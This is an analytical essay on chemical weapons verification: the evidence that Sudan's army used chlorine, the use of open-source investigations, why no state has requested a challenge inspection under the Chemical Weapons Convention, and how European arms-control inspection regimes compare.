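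The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* set a common standard for investigators who gather evidence online. The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2020, partly so that courts and commissions of inquiry could use what these investigators found. Under the protocol, investigators log their searches, collect no more personal data than they need, and verify each item by examining its source, technical properties and content. The protocol is not binding and sets no threshold for proof. Following it makes an investigation easier for others to check, which matters when the accused government is certain to contest the result.

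### Why footage rarely identifies a chemical

A geolocated video can place a munition at a particular site, and the munition's shape may reveal who makes or uses that type. The video rarely shows what the munition contained. Sarin vapour is invisible, and white smoke could be tear gas, a smokescreen or burning debris. Many irritants can cause coughing and sore eyes.

Chlorine is a partial exception because a dense cloud of it is yellow-green. But a camera can distort colours and other substances produce coloured smoke, so investigators still need samples, medical evidence or good witnesses. Even samples may not settle whether chlorine was used, since it disperses quickly and experts can disagree about the traces, as they did over Douma.

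### The United States accuses Sudan

Sudan's army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. On 16 January 2025 the United States sanctioned Burhan and alleged that his army had used chemical weapons. *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States published no evidence. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that American officials believed the army had used chemical weapons at least twice in 2024.

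A formal determination against Sudan's government followed on 24 April 2025, and the State Department made it public in May. The resulting sanctions took effect in late June, restricting US exports to Sudan and Sudan's access to US government credit. Flatoff reports that a second round took effect on 20 July 2026 and barred airlines owned by Sudan's government from flying to or from the United States.

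### France 24's investigation

For about nine months after the first sanctions, outsiders had little evidence beyond the US government's claims. In October 2025 the French broadcaster France 24 published an investigation with C4ADS, an American non-profit that traces illicit networks. The investigation covered two incidents, on 5 and 13 September 2024, around the al-Jaili oil refinery and the Garri military base north of Khartoum. The RSF held both sites at the time.

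France 24 geolocated images of metal chlorine containers lying near small craters, and a video of a yellow-green cloud. Its journalists also interviewed witnesses and found posts about the events from accounts sympathetic to each side. Human Rights Watch independently verified the geolocation, and its *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* describes this material as the first made public to corroborate the American allegations.

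Kimball reports that France 24 also traced the chlorine to an Indian exporter, Chemtrade International Corporation. The company said its Sudanese customer had promised to use the chemical only to treat drinking water. This was plausible because about 17 million people in Sudan lack safe water. The trade records therefore help explain where the chlorine came from but cannot show who turned it into a weapon.

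The case against the army depends largely on the containers having fallen from the air. Kimball notes that no other armed group in Sudan has the air power for such an attack. Sudan's government says the RSF has drones, but few drones could lift a full steel chlorine container. A refinery might keep chlorine to treat its own water, so a container on the ground would prove little by itself. The craters and the cloud make that explanation less likely, but an inspector would want to examine the containers for damage from a fall.

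Human Rights Watch called on all members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to support an OPCW investigation, including a challenge inspection. It also urged the United States to publish the evidence behind its sanctions on Burhan.

### Leaked files and eight witnesses

In September 2026 The New York Times and The Washington Post published material that pointed to a weapons programme as well as individual attacks. Libertad Digital, a Spanish news site, reported that the material comprised about 150 documents, photographs, videos and audio recordings covering six months of 2024. According to The National, the newspapers described bomb tests in the desert, a secret stockpile and an attempt to conceal both.

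These files could establish a breach even if nobody proved an attack, because the treaty bans making chemical weapons as well as using them. Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told The National that the images showed gas canisters adapted as munitions, which would itself violate the treaty. Using chlorine to treat water is legal, but fitting chlorine canisters with a mechanism for breaking them open has no obvious civilian purpose.

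The files' value as evidence depends on whether they are genuine. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) reports that The Washington Post consulted more than 20 officials and experts but cautioned that proof of a programme would require access to sites, witnesses and physical evidence. According to Libertad Digital, specialists including Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University want the OPCW to authenticate the files.

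On 9 September, Euronews' *Investigation alleges chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026) reported on a 32-page report by former OPCW officials, who had interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. The witnesses included emergency responders, a health worker and people who said they had been exposed. Two described events at the refinery in September 2024. They recalled a military aircraft, barrel-like objects, strange smells and changes to nearby plants, and said that about 20 workers had developed acute breathing problems.

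The team found the accounts credible and consistent with exposure to toxic chemicals. It did not identify the substance and considered the gaps in the evidence too large to conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). Two of the former officials told Euronews separately that the September incident might have involved chlorine. *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used* (Harding, 2026) reports the bolder view that the refinery attack presents a "very strong" circumstantial case.

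The National's coverage, *Former watchdog officials further reveal Sudan Armed Forces' use of chemical weapons* (2026), went beyond the report by treating the army's use of chemical weapons as established, which the former officials had been careful not to do.

The interviews support France 24's findings because two people described from memory much of what the videos and photographs show. But France 24 had published almost a year earlier, so the witnesses could have seen its footage. The combined evidence makes a chlorine attack at the refinery likely, but there is less evidence for the other places named in the allegations, including Al-Jazira, Sennar and Darfur.

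### Sudan's denial and its own inquiry

Sudan rejected the American allegations as "baseless and unfounded" on 23 May 2025 and sent the denial to the UN Security Council (Sudan 2025). Its foreign ministry complained that the United States should have gone through the OPCW. The treaty obliges members to consult one another about compliance but allows them to do so directly, so the United States was free to deal with Sudan itself. It told the Council in March 2026 that it had engaged consistently with Sudanese officials since its determination. Choosing to deal with Sudan directly made the accusation harder for other members to assess.

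Burhan, who commands the army under suspicion, appointed a national committee on 29 May to investigate. His foreign ministry had already said it did not believe the allegations. The committee's interim report, which reached the OPCW's Executive Council in July 2026, found no evidence of chemical weapons use in the locations it had examined. Britain had demanded in March that Sudan release the findings "without further delay", according to Rampling.

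Sudan's health ministry also reported finding no chemical or radioactive contamination, unusual deaths or suspicious munitions in Khartoum state or elsewhere, according to Sudan's state news agency, SUNA (2026). The measurements were taken after the army retook Khartoum in April 2025, at least six months after the alleged attacks at the refinery. Chlorine gas would have dispersed long before then, and radiation readings can't show whether it was used. The reported absence of suspicious munitions is more relevant, but the army had controlled the area before independent investigators could search it.

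### Which states asked Sudan for an explanation?

The formal requests came months before France 24 published its findings. OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) records who sent them and that all were made under Article IX, paragraph 4.

| Date in 2025 | State or body | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Mauritania | Requested clarification |
| 11 June | Chad | Requested clarification |
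| 13 June | Guinea-Bissau | Wrote in support of Mauritania and Chad |
| 16 June | Benin | Requested clarification |
| 17 June | Council chair | Forwarded the three requests and the supporting letter to Sudan |
| 23 June | OPCW | Informed Council members of Sudan's reply |
| 8–11 July | Executive Council | Noted the requests and the reply, and kept the matter open |

Libertad Digital also lists South Africa, but the OPCW's records do not. South Africa spoke for the African group when the Council discussed the requests, which may explain the error.

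Mauritania (2025) asked whether anyone had used or deployed chemical weapons in the war, and whether Sudan possessed any or knew of any on its territory. It also asked how the national committee could be impartial when the foreign ministry had prejudged the outcome, and whether independent investigators would take part. Mauritania based its concern on the American determination and other members' worries. The later videos and leaked files would have supported much more specific questions about a named refinery, a workshop and a shipment of chlorine, but reportedly no state has sent such a request since they appeared.

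Sky News Arabia (2026) reported that the Council decided again in October 2025 to keep the matter open, and that the European Union confirmed a year later that it was still open. South Africa told the same session that any allegation needed an impartial investigation based on evidence.

Sudan will leave the Council in May 2027. The United States had questioned its right to a seat, and several news outlets called its departure a diplomatic setback. But Rwanda, which no one had accused, is leaving at the same time, so ordinary rotation may explain at least part of the change.

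### Did Washington give the OPCW its evidence?

On 24 November 2026 Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told the annual conference that "no detailed information has been shared with the secretariat". She called this disappointing and asked members to submit what they had, confidentially if necessary (allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations*).

Dallafior's statement resolves most of a dispute between Khartoum and Washington. Sudan maintains that the United States never gave the OPCW documented evidence. The National reported that in July 2026 the American delegation said it had shared its assessment with the Sudanese authorities, which is a different claim. Dallafior's account is the best available because she was describing her own staff's records. By that date, detailed American evidence had not reached the Secretariat. She did not rule out that Washington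 had sent a summary or briefed friendly governments privately.

It is still unclear what Sudan received. According to Sudan Tribune, its delegation said in July 2025 that Washington had agreed to supply the data behind the accusation. A year later, Sudan's foreign ministry complained that it had received no physical or technical evidence. Both governments could be telling the truth, because an assessment can set out conclusions without the evidence for them.

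Sudan and the United States also disagree about whether American investigators went to Sudan. In *Sudan says U.S. ignored offer to verify chemical weapons allegations* (2026), Sudan Tribune reports the foreign ministry's complaint that Washington never answered an invitation to send experts. A few weeks earlier, Sudan's UN envoy had told the Security Council that an American team had inspected four sites and taken samples. The United States says it sent no investigators. The ministry's complaint fits the American account better than the envoy's, but no published record settles the question.

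SUNA used Dallafior's remark to argue that the accusations lacked proof. She had said that members were not sharing information, not that none existed. Her remark does mean that the OPCW could not yet evaluate the American case, and Sudan can fairly point that out.

### Public reconstructions in Syria

On Syria, private investigators made findings that physical evidence later supported, but they also made at least one serious mistake. Bellingcat, an investigative group that works largely from public material, studied photographs of metal fragments from the crater at Khan Shaykhun. It matched a filling cap to a Syrian chemical bomb, partly using diagrams presented by Russia's defence ministry. In 2026, Syria's new government found bombs of the type used at Khan Shaykhun, which supports the match.

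In September 2013 Human Rights Watch took the directions of two rocket strikes on Ghouta from the UN inspectors' report and traced them back across a map. The lines crossed at a Republican Guard base more than nine kilometres from the impact sites. Anyone could easily check the lines, but it took specialists to find the mistaken assumption about the rockets' range. A few months later the weapons analysts Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol calculated that the larger type of rocket could fly only about two kilometres. Their estimate undermined the argument for that base, but it did not clear the Syrian army, which could have fired from somewhere closer.

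### The men who followed Navalny

After laboratories identified the type of poison used on Alexei Navalny in 2020, journalists looked for the people who had used it. That December, Bellingcat, The Insider, Der Spiegel and CNN named members of a unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. They compared phone and travel records and found that officers with chemical or medical training had repeatedly travelled to the same places as Navalny since 2017, including on the trip on which he fell ill.

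The most useful records were not public, and Bellingcat bought them on Russia's black market for personal data, where people with access to official and telephone databases sell information from them. The purchases gave the Russian government grounds to attack Bellingcat's methods, but so many matching journeys were unlikely to be coincidence. President Vladimir Putin denied that the security services had tried to kill Navalny but did not deny that they had watched him.

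The travel records pointed to surveillance but could not show that the men had poisoned Navalny. Navalny then telephoned one of them, pretending to be an official's aide, and recorded him discussing how he had cleaned Navalny's clothes. The FSB called the recording a fake. Britain and the United States imposed sanctions on several of the named men in August 2021.

### How official bodies use outside evidence

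The OPCW treats public reports mainly as leads until it has begun an investigation. Dallafior told the Council in October 2026 that her staff were monitoring reports from Sudan, but monitoring gives them no right to enter the country. Once investigators have a mandate, they can interview the person who filmed a video, ask for the original file and compare the footage with samples. Ukraine also included a Telegram video in its own case over the Illinka attack.

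Courts also use open-source evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based largely on videos of killings posted on social media. The court's judges weigh an item's relevance and reliability rather than excluding it because it came from the internet. Werfalli died before trial, so the defence never had a chance to challenge the videos.

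A newspaper or charity cannot trigger a challenge inspection, because the treaty gives that right only to its members. Governments accepted intrusive inspections on the understanding that another government would have to make the accusation openly and answer for abusing the procedure. Outsiders have made no such commitment. Likewise, only governments can request clarification or submit reports under the Secretary-General's Mechanism.

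Outsiders can still give their evidence to a government willing to use it. The treaty does not require the information in an inspection request to be secret or to come from the requesting state's agencies. Any other member could attach France 24's footage and the press files to a request concerning Sudan.

### Can investigators trust what they find online?

Sudan has accused its critics of deliberately falsifying facts. Someone could move a chlorine container, dig a crater and film the result, and geolocation would confirm only where the footage was shot. Several independent recordings make such staging harder, especially if they show the cloud as well as the container. Staging remains possible, which is why the position of the cylinders at Douma was still disputed after inspectors had seen them.

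Partisan sources are unavoidable when one army controls the site. RSF fighters had every reason to publicise an attack on themselves, and Sudan accuses the United Arab Emirates of arming them (Sudan Tribune). The National, which has covered the allegations extensively, is published in the UAE's capital, Abu Dhabi. These interests are grounds for checking the evidence rather than discarding it. Accounts from sources sympathetic to the army are valuable here because those sources had less to gain from confirming the incidents, and the Indian exporter had no evident stake in the war.

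Convincing synthetic video makes it easier to fabricate evidence and easier for governments to dismiss genuine footage as AI-generated. An early archived copy offers some protection, because a clip archived in September 2024 could not have been made with a 2026 video generator. Leaked files that first surfaced in 2026 lack that protection. Anyone defending them would need the original devices, the people who created the files, or details that an inspector can confirm on the ground.

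Better verification can do less about selective coverage than about other objections. People film attacks where they have phones and a signal, and journalists choose the incidents with the best pictures. SUNA argues that the chemical allegations divert attention from atrocities by the RSF. UN bodies have accused both sides of war crimes, and attention to one side does not excuse the other. Still, the amount of footage is a poor measure of how often either side used chemicals. Investigators can interview refugees from places that produced no footage, as the former OPCW officials began doing in Nairobi, but eight witnesses are too few to represent a country at war.

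## Why has no state ever requested a challenge inspection?

Sudan is the latest case in which a serious accusation has not led to a request for a challenge inspection. Governments seldom explain why they decided against requesting one, so most explanations come from scholars and former officials, who infer them from the treaty's rules and states' past behavior.

### A clean report could clear a guilty state

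Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer at Kyoto University, warned in 2006 that an inspection might let a suspected state declare its innocence while other members remained suspicious. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, quotes this objection and largely accepts it, although he wants states to use the procedure. He expected that if an inspection found nothing, Assad would use the result to discredit the OPCW. Laura Holgate, an official in the Obama administration, similarly worried that a fruitless investigation of chemical attacks in Syria would give Russia something to use against the organisation.

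A clean report is poor evidence of innocence if the inspection was unlikely to catch a breach. Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival has broken the treaty, and an inspection would catch a real breach 30 per cent of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still be about 86 per cent sure. If the inspection would have caught 70 per cent of breaches, the government's confidence should fall to about 73 per cent. Even after a weak inspection, though, the accused state will present a clean report as an acquittal, and undecided governments will have an official document to cite.

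Greengarden replies that the treaty puts no limit on the number of requests, so the accuser can try again. Three inspections, each with a 30 per cent chance of catching a violator, would together catch one about 66 per cent of the time if the chances were independent, but they wouldn't be, because the host would learn from each visit. Members must also refrain from unfounded requests, and after each clean report the accuser would find it harder to argue that its next request was well founded.

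### Evidence can disappear before the inspectors get in

Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, has doubts about an inspection over Navalny's death because, he told Meduza, staff at an ordinary laboratory could easily remove any traces of epibatidine before inspectors arrived.

Blum is probably right about the laboratory. Killing one man takes very little poison, so there may never have been a stockpile to find. The accusers would also have to name the laboratory, and it is unclear whether they have any evidence beyond their own test results. The prison was at least at a known location, with staff to interview and medical records to read, but two years had passed since Navalny's death, and the Russian authorities controlled both the staff and the records.

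FDD's *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026) urged the United States and its partners to push for inspections at suspect Russian facilities. It proposed that members suspend Russia's voting rights and impose collective penalties if Russia refused access. The accusers could then gain from a refusal even if they had little hope of finding the poison, although members would still have to vote for the penalties.

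Blum's objection is weaker for a large weapons programme. A government can't wash away tonnes of chemical agent, and production equipment is hard to hide in the four and a half days before inspectors must get inside. Some residues also last for years. Greengarden cites a forensic team that found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after Iraqi aircraft bombed it. Evidence is most likely to be lost when it consists of small quantities of poison or weapons that fit on a lorry.

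### A request reveals what the accuser knows

A request must include the information behind the suspicion, and even a short one can give clues about the accuser's intelligence sources. If the accuser names one building in a large complex, the accused state may conclude that someone who works there is an informant, or that its telephones are not secure. Tucker expected the need to protect sources to influence when the first request came and which state it concerned.

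According to Greengarden, the risk of exposing secret intelligence mattered less in Syria, where victims and witnesses had posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks. An accuser could have used the videos to show that attacks had happened. But it would also have needed to know where to send inspectors, and footage of victims doesn't show where an army keeps its chemicals. The accuser could still withhold some of its intelligence, since the treaty sets no standard of proof for a request. Other governments might then be slow to trust its claims after the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

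### The accused can make a request of its own

Asada and Tucker both raised the possibility that requesting an inspection could provoke retaliation. Cuba had already accused the United States of breaking the chemical weapons treaty at its naval base at Guantanamo Bay, and a government that wanted to embarrass Washington could use that allegation.

Greengarden proposes that several states request an inspection together, so that no single accuser attracts the retaliation. He also expects the Executive Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. That is doubtful, because blocking any request takes 31 of the Council's 41 votes. Only 15 members voted against Russia's proposal for a joint investigation of the Salisbury attack. That vote was on a different question, but it suggests that Western governments could not count on 31 votes to block a request from Russia or one of its allies.

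A state that requests an inspection should therefore be prepared to host one. A government with no chemical weapons could probably accept that, since British officials found from practice that they could allow some access to even their most sensitive buildings. It would still have to prepare its sites carefully, and its armed forces might well object to doing so for the sake of an accusation against another state.

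### A failed inspection could damage the treaty

Trapp writes that members seem to have feared that formal investigations in Syria would be too risky politically. They may also have feared that a badly executed investigation would damage the procedures themselves. Tucker made a similar point in 2002, writing that the first challenge inspection would set the tone for all the others and set a precedent for other disarmament treaties, including any future inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

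The first request would probably start a legal dispute. China, Iran and Russia have maintained that a state must exhaust every form of consultation before it can ask for an inspection. The European Union disagrees, pointing out that a draft said states "shall" first try to settle a matter by consultation, and that the negotiators weakened this to "should, whenever possible". The EU's argument is stronger, but the accused state could still use the dispute to portray the request as illegitimate.

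Avoiding the formal procedures created other problems. Trapp notes that members never negotiated terms of reference for the OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria or for the team that checked Syria's declaration. Both bodies depended on what the Syrian and later the Russian government would support, which left them open to accusations of bias and poor procedure. Members may have avoided a public failure of the challenge inspection, but they left the OPCW's staff to defend the two bodies used instead.

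### Other responses are quieter or stronger

For the OPCW's first 15 years, the Executive Council took nearly all its decisions by consensus and put off those it could not agree on. Trapp cites one observer who called this a "culture of deferral". When members failed to submit declarations or pass the necessary laws, the OPCW treated the failures as implementation problems rather than non-compliance. This approach worked reasonably well with governments that meant to comply. It also helped in a more serious case, when some members, chiefly Russia and the United States, were about to miss the final 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. The members spent more than a year negotiating extra reports and visits, and kept the treaty's article on sanctions out of the decision.

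Governments used to working this way are likely to see a demand for an inspection as a serious step. Jean Pascal Zanders told Greengarden that states "do not wish to rock the boat".

Trapp records that after the Salisbury attack, Britain invited the OPCW's experts, ran a criminal investigation at home and demanded an explanation from Russia without following Article IX. British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian weapons programme but never formally raised it as a compliance matter. Britain had access to the patients and the contaminated sites, so the OPCW's experts were very likely to find something there, whereas inspectors in Russia might have found nothing.

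A government that has already made up its mind can also act alone, by imposing sanctions or, at much greater risk, using force. Neither requires an OPCW inspection. Members can exert pressure through Executive Council elections too. Russia lost its seat in 2023 and, Meduza reports, failed to win it back in 2024 and 2025.

### Disuse makes a first request look extreme

Tucker warned that the longer challenge inspections remained unused, the more politically charged they would become and the more proof an accuser would have to offer. By 2002, after only five years, some officials and analysts thought the procedure would lose its credibility unless a state used it soon. In January of that year John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, complained that some members wrongly portrayed a request as "an abuse of political power". He called challenge inspections a "flexible and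 indispensable tool", but the United States did not request one.

Disuse can explain why states still avoid the procedure, but not why they avoided it in the first few years. From September 2013, members also had a separate right to name sites for inspection in Syria. Trapp considers that right stronger than an ordinary challenge inspection because the Council had no power to stop it. It was new, so it had no history of disuse, and it applied to a country that had just admitted to having chemical weapons. Members apparently never used it, which suggests that Article IX's reputation was not the main obstacle, and that they either lacked a site they were confident about or did not want to say how they knew of one.

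Nathan Busch and Joseph Pilat, in a book on verification, fault the OPCW for not pursuing challenge inspections of suspect states. A reviewer of the book (NDU Press, 2018) objects that such demands may go further than member states want. The objection is sound because the OPCW's staff cannot request a challenge inspection.

### Iran: repeated accusations and no request

In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it. According to Greengarden, the United States alleged in 2000 that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and had "several thousand metric tons" of agent, some of it already in weapons. Iran denied this, and the United States never requested an inspection to settle the matter.

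The fear that evidence would disappear does not explain this case well. Syria declared a smaller stockpile, yet the last shipment left the country nine months later. Iran could hardly have moved several thousand tonnes in a few days without anyone noticing, though the United States would have had to know where the weapons were.

Tucker suggested that Washington may not have wanted to disclose the intelligence behind its accusation. That is plausible, especially if the intelligence came from someone inside the programme. American agencies may also have had an estimate of the total but no reliable location, so an inspection might have found nothing. The public evidence isn't enough to choose between these explanations, and both may be true.

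The United States was also in a poor position to accuse others at first. Trapp lists it among the members that met their obligations late, because it was slow to pass the necessary legislation and declare its chemical industry. This was far less serious than keeping a secret stockpile, but Iran could have cited it in reply or as grounds for its own request.

### Should Washington have requested an inspection before striking Syria?

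After the Douma attack of April 2018, Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross asked why the United States had not requested a challenge inspection if it knew enough about Syria's chemical weapons sites to bomb them. Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, developed the question into an argument.

The United States, Britain and France had fired more than 100 missiles at three sites, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Greengarden argues that governments with such precise targets could easily have specified an inspection site. He also counts 12 Council members that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported the strikes, one more than the 11 needed to stop the Council from blocking an inspection. The 12 include the three governments that would have requested the inspection and so could not have voted. Their missing votes would still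 have helped them, because under the red-light rule an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to block it.

However, Barzah was a difficult choice for a first challenge inspection because the OPCW was already inspecting it. In November 2016 the Council had ordered two visits a year. The November 2017 visit found no chemicals listed in the treaty and no activity that broke the rules.

Greengarden suspects that Syria had too much warning. Syria learned of the first visit on 19 January 2017, postponed it on security grounds and admitted the team on 25 February. The inspectors did not see every part of the site. A challenge inspection would have cut the delay from more than five weeks to days and required Syria to record the vehicles leaving the site.

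A challenge inspection would have given inspectors a weaker right of access than they already had. The Council's 2016 decision entitled them to unfettered access to every building and room at Barzah, whereas a challenge inspection would have been subject to managed access. If Syria would not comply with the 2016 decision, it was unlikely to allow more access under the weaker rules, and the inspection might well have produced another clean report.

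The three governments had also already concluded that Syria carried out the attack. They wanted to punish it and deter another, not resolve a doubt. Missiles had a poor record of doing either. In April 2017 the United States had fired 59 missiles at the airbase it blamed for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Aircraft were taking off from the base again within hours, and the Douma attack came a year later. After the 2018 strikes, American officials said that Syria stored a large quantity of its chemical weapons elsewhere.

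Greengarden is right that an inspection would have avoided the legal objections to the strikes and the danger to people nearby. It might also have preserved evidence the missiles destroyed. He is less convincing when he calls it the most effective way to stop Assad's chemical attacks, because a report on Barzah would have done little about weapons stored elsewhere. The strikes also did not rule out a later inspection. Greengarden urged the United States and its allies to request one when the fighting had subsided, but they did not. The choice of force over inspection may therefore explain why no state requested an inspection in April 2018, but it can't explain why none did in the years that followed.

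### An illustrative sum

A small calculation shows how these risks can outweigh a strong suspicion. Suppose that a confirmed breach is worth 10 points to the accuser, a clean report costs it 6, and making the request costs 1 whatever happens. The accuser is 90 per cent sure of the breach, and the inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of detecting a breach if there is one. The chance of a confirmed breach is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent, which leaves a 73 per cent chance of a clean report. The expected value of the request is:

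0.27 × 10 − 0.73 × 6 − 1 = −2.68

| Accuser's confidence in the breach | Chance of detecting it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | −2.68 |
| 100% | 30% | −2.20 |
| 90% | About 49% | 0 |
| 90% | 70% | +3.08 |

The values are invented, so the results don't measure any real decision. They do show that with a 30 per cent chance of detection, even an accuser that is certain of the other state's guilt should expect to lose. Raising that chance to 70 per cent makes a far greater difference than becoming certain of guilt. This fits the Syrian record, in which governments were confident that Assad had kept chemical weapons but apparently not sure enough where to send inspectors.

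This calculation leaves out the value of a refusal. A government with weapons to hide might well refuse an inspection, as Tucker's workshop expected, and that would support the accusation. Suppose half of guilty governments would refuse, and a refusal is worth 5 points, half as much as a confirmed breach. The first row of the table then changes from −2.68 to +0.11, so a request that looked like a clear mistake would roughly break even.

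The sum also omits effects on other states. An inspection might deter future violators, which would benefit every member, although only the accuser would bear the burden of requesting it. The sum compares a request only with doing nothing, so an accuser that could gain more from sanctions would choose them even if an inspection had a positive value.

### Can an unused right still deter?

Bolton described challenge inspections as a deterrent as well as a way to establish facts, and a deterrent can work without anyone using it. A government that wants to make chemical weapons must plan for inspectors who could arrive within days. It may have to keep its operation small, spread it over several sites and avoid equipment that would be hard to remove. These precautions make cheating slower and more expensive.

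There would be no requests if the threat of inspection deterred every violation, or if every member had decided that the procedure was useless. The absence of requests is therefore not evidence of either success or failure, and any judgement has to rest on what else is known about members' behaviour.

Syria shows that the threat of an inspection did not deter every member. Masterson, in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, suggests that the lack of any precedent may have led Assad's government to think it could keep and use chemical weapons with little risk of a penalty. This is possible, but the government kept using them after the American missile strike of 2017, and inspectors probably would not have frightened it more than the strike did.

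The threat of a challenge inspection may still have restrained governments that care more about their reputation or are not fighting for survival. Outsiders would not see those cases, just as they would not see a violator that had hidden its weapons successfully. The treaty probably has some deterrent effect of this kind, but it is likely to weaken each time a government makes a serious accusation without requesting an inspection, since future violators then have less reason to expect one.

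### Could requests become ordinary?

Masterson proposed in 2021 that members set a precedent for challenge inspections and that the OPCW hold a mock one every year. The last mock inspection she counted was the 2011 exercise in Thailand. Regular exercises would reduce the danger of a badly run first inspection. Masterson also expects them to show that the OPCW would not hesitate to start a real inspection, but that decision belongs to the members. A violator has to worry about whether another government will request an inspection, and a mock inspection is little evidence of that.

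Greengarden's proposed joint request addresses the political risk more directly and requires no change to the treaty. Governments already act jointly on lesser measures, as when 45 members put questions to Russia over Navalny in 2021. Requesting an inspection would be riskier for them, because each could face a request in return. They would also need to agree on what intelligence to share, and the risk of a leak would rise with the number of governments that saw it.

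States could also begin with a dispute in which little is at stake, such as whether a chemical plant should have been declared. Trapp notes that members have interpreted the rules on declaring industrial sites differently, so the disagreement would be real. The request would not accuse the host of making weapons, the requesting state would have few secrets to protect, and a finding of compliance would embarrass neither side. The OPCW would also learn whether it could get a team and its equipment to a site on time.

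A state with a minor concern would gain little from requesting a challenge inspection, and most governments would probably prefer to make a few telephone calls. Two friendly states could volunteer to set a precedent, but a request without a real concern behind it might count as an abuse of the procedure. They could instead arrange an inspection by mutual agreement, which would be good practice but would not be a challenge inspection.

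Even a genuine low-stakes case would set only a partial precedent. A government accused of hiding nerve agent could reply that a dispute over a factory's paperwork was irrelevant to its own case. The next state to request an inspection would still need to know which building to have inspected, but it would no longer be making the first request in the treaty's history, and the inspectors would have done the job before.

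## Which fact-finding procedures do states use, and why those?

European armies have inspected one another thousands of times since the 1980s, often at short notice and usually without any public accusation. Human rights experts have investigated governments under an OSCE procedure that the accused state cannot stop. Comparing these procedures with ones that governments don't use helps to test explanations for why no state has used challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

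### Inspecting armies by quota

The Stockholm Document of 1986 gave 35 states the right to inspect one another's military activities in Europe. The host had to agree within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request, but no state had to accept more than three inspections a year. The document reserved inspections for cases where compliance was in doubt, yet governments soon treated them as routine. American officers carried out the first in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

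The Vienna Document of 1990, which states have updated several times, built on these rules. According to the OSCE, each state must still accept up to three inspections a year, though it can keep inspectors out of some sensitive areas. Officers also make evaluation visits to check what a state has reported about a military unit. The encyclopedia article *Vienna Document* gives annual averages of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits from 1992 to 2012. The OSCE's *Meeting of the Heads of Verification Centres*, a notice from before the 2011 update, gives a similar total of about 150 visits a year.

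The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) treaty, also of 1990, limited the tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep in Europe. Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, counts 2,351 inspections between the treaty's entry into force and November 1995, or about two a day. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, quotas required each state to accept a set number of inspections at its declared sites and a separate number of challenge inspections elsewhere, and limited how many it could carry out itself.

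The *Protocol on Inspection*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, limited a CFE challenge inspection to a "specified area" of up to 65 square kilometres. The host could refuse, but then had to give reasonable assurance that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty. In the three years from November 1992, American teams carried out 45 declared-site inspections and six challenge inspections, according to the Federation's *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue*. In April 1994 one team used a challenge inspection to visit an area at Arkhangelsk, in northern Russia, because the coastal defence and naval aviation forces there were exempt from declared-site inspections.

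Arguments about access rarely grew into diplomatic disputes. At Marina Gorka in Belarus, the hosts gave an American team a map that left out parts of the base, then refused to let the team enter those parts. The team chief recorded the refusal as an "ambiguity" and went on to inspect 240 pieces of treaty-limited equipment. American teams recorded only seven ambiguities over three years.

The burden of inspection was uneven. Wallner found that the Eastern states received, on average, more than twice as many inspections as they carried out, and that Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova carried out none. Inspecting alone was expensive, but NATO members shared the planning and the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* points out that the United States was never an inspected state because it had no territory in the treaty's area. Inspectors could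 still visit American forces stationed in Europe.

### When the stakes rose

The quotas made it easy to ask for an inspection but gave a host that was planning a war no reason to cooperate. By October 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea, 27 states had taken part in 19 checks in Ukraine under the Vienna Document, and 11 states in five checks in Russia. None of the checks could cover the parts of Ukraine that its government did not control.

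In April 2021 Sweden and Estonia sent inspectors to check whether Russia was keeping forces near Voronezh, not far from the Ukrainian border. *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox* (Glod 2025) reports that they found no evidence of supplies, equipment or vehicles being delivered there. Inspectors can describe only what they see on the day. In January 2022 Russia refused a planned Latvian inspection of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, citing the pandemic, and in February it invaded Ukraine, ten months after the Voronezh inspection.

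States can also exploit a quota. According to Glod, Russia and Belarus often used up their Vienna Document visit quotas early in the year by inviting each other, which left few visits for other states. Russia suspended the CFE treaty in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, after which NATO's members suspended it too.

States have used other Vienna Document procedures much less. A state can demand an explanation of another's unusual military activities and then call an emergency meeting, but there had been fewer than 11 such meetings by mid-February 2022. Glod found that no state had ever invoked the procedure for clarifying dangerous military incidents. Unusual troop movements are less common than opportunities for a routine visit, which explains some of the difference in use. Still, governments inspected one another about 90 times a year but very seldom used the procedure that required them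 to name a suspicious act.

### The Moscow Mechanism

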